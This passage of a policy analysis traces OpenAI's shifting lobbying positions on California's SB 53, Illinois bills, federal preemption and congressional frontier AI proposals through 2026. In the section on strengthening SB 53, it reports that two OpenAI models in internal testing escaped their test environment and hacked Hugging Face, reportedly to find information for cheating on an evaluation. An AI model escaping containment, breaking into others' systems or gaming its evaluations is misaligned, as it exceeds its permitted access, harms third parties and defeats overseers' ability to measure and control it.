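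*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), an essay on Substack, also prefers a robust federal framework to a patchwork of state laws, but it objects that OpenAI confused harmonizing rules with replacing them. Harmonizing rules means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate forms while each government keeps its power to enforce. Lehane's proposal would have replaced California's rules with a voluntary code that treats public disclosure as largely optional, or with federal tests whose results may stay secret. The essay misquotes Lehane in several places. In one, it has him asking the state to recognize "compliance" with outside frameworks, a stricter condition than the signature he proposed. The essay's main objection therefore applies more strongly to the real letter than to the misquoted version.

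The essay also faults OpenAI for not setting out principles for a federal safety law, while its co-founder Greg Brockman and allies pledged more than $100 million to fight state regulation. As with the March proposal, the objection was that OpenAI wanted federal rules to take priority over state ones before there were any federal rules to comply with.

Lehane's second request was to exempt smaller developers, because large companies can better bear the cost of compliance. SB 53 already did much of this. In late August, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed an independent audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still warned after the signing that the law could squeeze out startups. Thomas Woodside, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told Nolan that such concerns were "overblown"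 because the law covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If California had granted both of Lehane's requests, its rules would have bound only large developers that had joined neither scheme.

Lehane also wrote that national frameworks allow safety testing "that a state simply cannot do", because it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. He was right about classified tests, such as those of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But California can enforce SB 53 without running such tests or having a security clearance, because the law requires companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. His argument also gives little support for the EU Code, which he listed as a "national" framework alongside CAISI, since European officials have no general access to American secrets.

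Finally, Lehane warned against creating a California Environmental Quality Act "for AI innovation". That 1970 law requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents have often used it to delay housing in court. The comparison is reasonable as a warning about unintended consequences, but it doesn't describe SB 53 accurately, because the bill requires no state approval before a release and leaves its main penalties to the AG. *The Safe Harbor Trap* suggests California's privacy rules as a closer match, since they require risk assessments without delaying new products.

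### One proposal for two audiences

OpenAI published the letter on 12 August with a post that changed the emphasis. In the letter, Lehane had urged Newsom to align California with "emerging global standards" and mentioned the EU Code first. The post (OpenAI, 2025) opened with the need for "clear national standards", put the federal agreement ahead of the Code, and presented global standards as a product of American leadership. It also said OpenAI had signed the Code, whereas Lehane had written a day earlier only that it intended to sign. The request stayed the same. OpenAI may have expected a Democratic governor to respond well to international standards and readers in Washington to prefer national ones.

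OpenAI's statements about European rules are harder to reconcile. In March, Lehane complained to the White House that some state bills were modeled on EU regulation and could burden American companies. Five months later, he cited an EU code as a reason to excuse companies from state law. These positions are consistent only if OpenAI cared mainly about how many sets of rules it faced, rather than where they came from.

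### What California accepted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but said it was "pleased" that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Nolan reported. OpenAI was probably referring to the clause that lets companies meet one of the law's requirements by following a federal standard instead.

| What OpenAI requested | What SB 53 provides |
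|---|---|
| Signing the EU Code counts as compliance | No such exemption |
| A federal safety agreement counts as compliance | A federal standard can replace the incident-reporting duty only, if the state designates it as substantially equivalent |
| No stated consequence for breaking the substitute scheme | Failing to meet the federal standard violates state law |
| Exemption for smaller developers | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |

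Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the law "a step forward" but wanted more transparency and rigorous third-party evaluations. He also considered the penalties relatively weak.

On 27 October, OpenAI again sought federal relief, asking the White House to work with Congress to preempt state laws on "frontier model security and safety" for companies that partner with CAISI. In the submission, Lehane (2025) welcomed state experiments on child safety, AI education and workforce training, but argued that federal regulation of frontier models should not outpace standards that were still "nascent". If Congress had agreed, OpenAI could have escaped SB 53 before the law took effect in January. OpenAI also signed the California memorandum on 27 October.

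## How did OpenAI's position on state law change in 2026?

OpenAI went from seeking relief from state frontier laws to backing them, and in August 2026 it asked California to make its law stricter. It also replaced its 2025 idea of a voluntary federal partnership with a call for mandatory federal rules. But in June it still asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework is in place. Its main policy posts in July and September neither repeated nor withdrew that request.

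### Two Illinois bills

OpenAI began the year supporting a permissive bill, Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on 4 February. Its central provision was a liability shield for frontier developers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The shield covered "critical harms", meaning cases where AI kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, causes property damage of $1 billion or more, or helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A victim's family could therefore have lost a lawsuit even after proving that the company was careless.

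Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in April. Its spokesman Cesar Fernandez said transparency legislation should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026).

About a month later, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward harmonized national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement. This explanation is weak because the safe harbor was the core of the bill.

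OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the much stronger Illinois bill that requires annual independent audits and became law in July. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so matching laws there already go some way toward a national standard.

### The June blueprint

OpenAI set out its plan for a federal law on 2 June, in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It called the approach "reverse federalism": states work out common rules first, and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Under the plan, frontier developers would have to:

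- test their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of more capable AI), and put safeguards in place
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
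- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make a trained model work, from theft
- refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers
- face enforceable consequences for breaking these rules.

OpenAI added that liability law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This is consistent with its May testimony in Illinois, though the word "blanket" means OpenAI could still support a narrower safe harbor, such as one for companies that pass an audit.

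The plan gives CAISI, the federal testing center, a larger role. Once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision on release and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

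In return, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over areas such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. OpenAI (2026) repeated the preemption request a day later in its public policy agenda, again on the condition that a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

The word "risks" makes this request broad. Congress could instead preempt only state laws that impose the same duties as the federal one, which would leave states free to address whatever Congress had missed. For example, the blueprint's incident-reporting duty covers deployed models, but in July, OpenAI models still in testing broke into another company's systems. If Congress had already enacted the blueprint as written, that duty would not have covered the breach, and California probably couldn't have required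 a report either, because its law would have addressed the same risks.

OpenAI's wording would be less of a threat to state AGs' lawsuits over ChatGPT, since general consumer protection laws aren't meant to regulate frontier risks. Some of those suits also demand limits on self-improving models, and it is less clear whether the wording would preempt those demands. In its passage on accountability, OpenAI didn't specify whether state AGs could enforce the new federal rules.

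### Reactions to the blueprint

The plan won praise from people who had criticized OpenAI's earlier proposals. Dean Ball, who had found the March 2025 preemption request confusing, called the plan "reasonable". He argued that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, was the way to avoid a licensing system. Later in June, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Ball in TheZvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the plan could be the minimum deal worth considering for people worried about catastrophe. But he wanted penalties far above $1 million and feared that a federal government with sole authority might not enforce the law. He also thought Congress might never return to the subject after preempting the states.

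The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focused on timing. Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a statute, whereas CAISI would need years to develop tests, define terms such as "severe risk" and certify assessors. State laws could therefore stop applying before the federal system worked. OpenAI's condition that a framework be "in place" does not rule this out, because a framework could count as in place once enacted, while CAISI is still hiring. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI has completed its first mandatory evaluations, but OpenAI did not propose that.

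The institute also pointed out that the value of CAISI's review would depend on its capacity, since a developer could release a model once the deadline passed. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

### A warning against "policy creep"

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) urged other states to copy the core of the three existing laws, which he listed as published risk assessments and safety frameworks, incident reporting, and independent audits. If states added much more, he wrote, they risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would be hard to enforce and divert developers' resources from safety. He omitted whistleblower protections from this list, although he included them among the duties that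 federal law should impose.

Lehane also warned against having states handle significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because he thought federal experts with access to classified information could do both better. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024. That argument gives little reason to stop a state from requiring a company to disclose a break-in.

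He did not ask for preemption in the July post, but he called for "a single national frontier safety regime" and referred readers to the blueprint for its essential elements. There is therefore little reason to think OpenAI had dropped its support for preemption.

### The request to strengthen SB 53

Five weeks later, OpenAI wanted California to go beyond that common core. In July, two models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

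On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would exclude a case where a model escaped and damaged only OpenAI's own systems.

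Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He was less impressed by the talk of reverse federalism, which he said "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

The Next Web noted that Politico doubted OpenAI could get the change through in time, with California's legislative session almost over. The effort seems to have failed, at least for 2026. When OpenAI endorsed a group of bills that had passed the legislature on 9 September, an SB 53 amendment was not among them, and Lehane referred to the proposal as something "we advocated in California".

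### Mandatory rules and four more bills

In his September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough because AI was starting to accelerate AI research. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. In March 2025, by contrast, he had proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership to the White House.

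Lehane also endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Governor Newsom:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors |
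| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for it, to follow federal screening standards |

Only SB 1119 would place heavy duties on a company like OpenAI. The other bills mainly concern assessors, auditors and DNA suppliers, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described AB 1864 as a rule for AI models. OpenAI (2026) had already supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August. It backed independent audits and limits on advertising to young people, and praised legislators for preserving teens' access to features such as ChatGPT's memory.

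OpenAI endorsed all four bills after the legislature had passed them, so its support could help persuade the governor to sign but could no longer win votes. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before and said it changed its position because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

He did not repeat the preemption request in September either. He wrote that states should act "until Congress acts", and that harmonizing their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But he again cited the blueprint as OpenAI's plan for federal law.

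### Does OpenAI still want to end state frontier laws?

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in the Guardian that companies can't "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

Under its blueprint, OpenAI wants states to stop regulating frontier safety, as critics say, but only after Congress passes strong, mandatory rules built on the states' own laws. That condition is a real change from its 2025 proposals.

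The disagreement is therefore about whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a 16 September letter asking Senate leaders for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. This would let states respond when Congress doesn't, though a single national standard would spare companies duplicate audits. The Hugging Face breach showed how quickly a new law can turn out to have a gap. SB 53 requires California to revisit its rules every year, and a federal law that displaced it would need an equally dependable way of updating its rules.

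### Would stricter rules protect OpenAI from competitors?

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that the proposed SB 53 changes could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has already paid for extra monitoring and security, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that competitors might struggle to afford the same. OpenAI had made the same point to Newsom a year earlier.

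Lehane replied to this general concern in September by writing that frontier rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to startups. SB 53's revenue threshold already largely limits its rules this way, so the objection is weak for small companies unless legislators lower the threshold. It is stronger for a competitor just above the threshold, which would face fixed costs similar to OpenAI's with much less revenue. Kimura accepted that the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

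### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is true only of the period after Newsom signed it. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and what it requested in a letter to Newsom that August would have exempted it from most of the bill's duties. Calvin, who followed the company's lobbying at the time, found the claim of support "a little funny".

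Lehane's admission that OpenAI had changed its mind covered only the four new California bills. A similar admission about SB 53 would have answered the criticism. The company's record on the New York and Illinois laws is better, and it has also supported independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill on frontier AI.

### The super PAC

Political funding by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complicates the company's message. He and his wife, Anna, have funded Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Super PACs backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have spent heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). Stan argues that OpenAI's positions would not seem contradictory if the company cares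 less about which government makes the rules than about "who holds the pen".

On 1 June, the day before the blueprint, OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It also said OpenAI had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign.

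The statement about donations is specific and would be risky to get wrong, but the claim of distance is harder to accept. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* described Brockman as the group's biggest donor and reported that Lehane, who writes OpenAI's policy posts, is considered a force behind the effort. OpenAI also did not say it disagreed with the group about preemption. Its own proposal differs mainly by specifying the safety rules Congress should adopt before overriding the states.

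### What Congress has proposed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, the same week as the blueprint. DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's three-year preemption clause could displace all three state frontier laws. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

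Lehane was more positive about the draft. In July he called it "a productive step forward" and described many of its provisions as "worthy of support", without mentioning the preemption clause.

Obernolte and Trahan then reworked their proposal as the FRONTIER Act. On 15 September, Lehane backed its requirement that the largest developers submit to independent audits, though OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill. OpenAI had not supported a federal mandate of this kind before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, although it had already asked Congress for annual audits in its blueprint. It also backed three bills on biological data and biosecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026).

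By 4 December, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte formally on the bill. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and a bipartisan House group had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

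| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Can the government block a release? | Does it override stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI and assessors it certifies | No | Yes, on the same frontier safety risks |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | No |
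| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | No |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, before Trahan revised it. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. All three congressional proposals conflict with the blueprint because they would let the federal government block releases and would still allow stricter state laws. Lehane promised in September to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", but OpenAI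 would have to accept both provisions to back any of these three in full.
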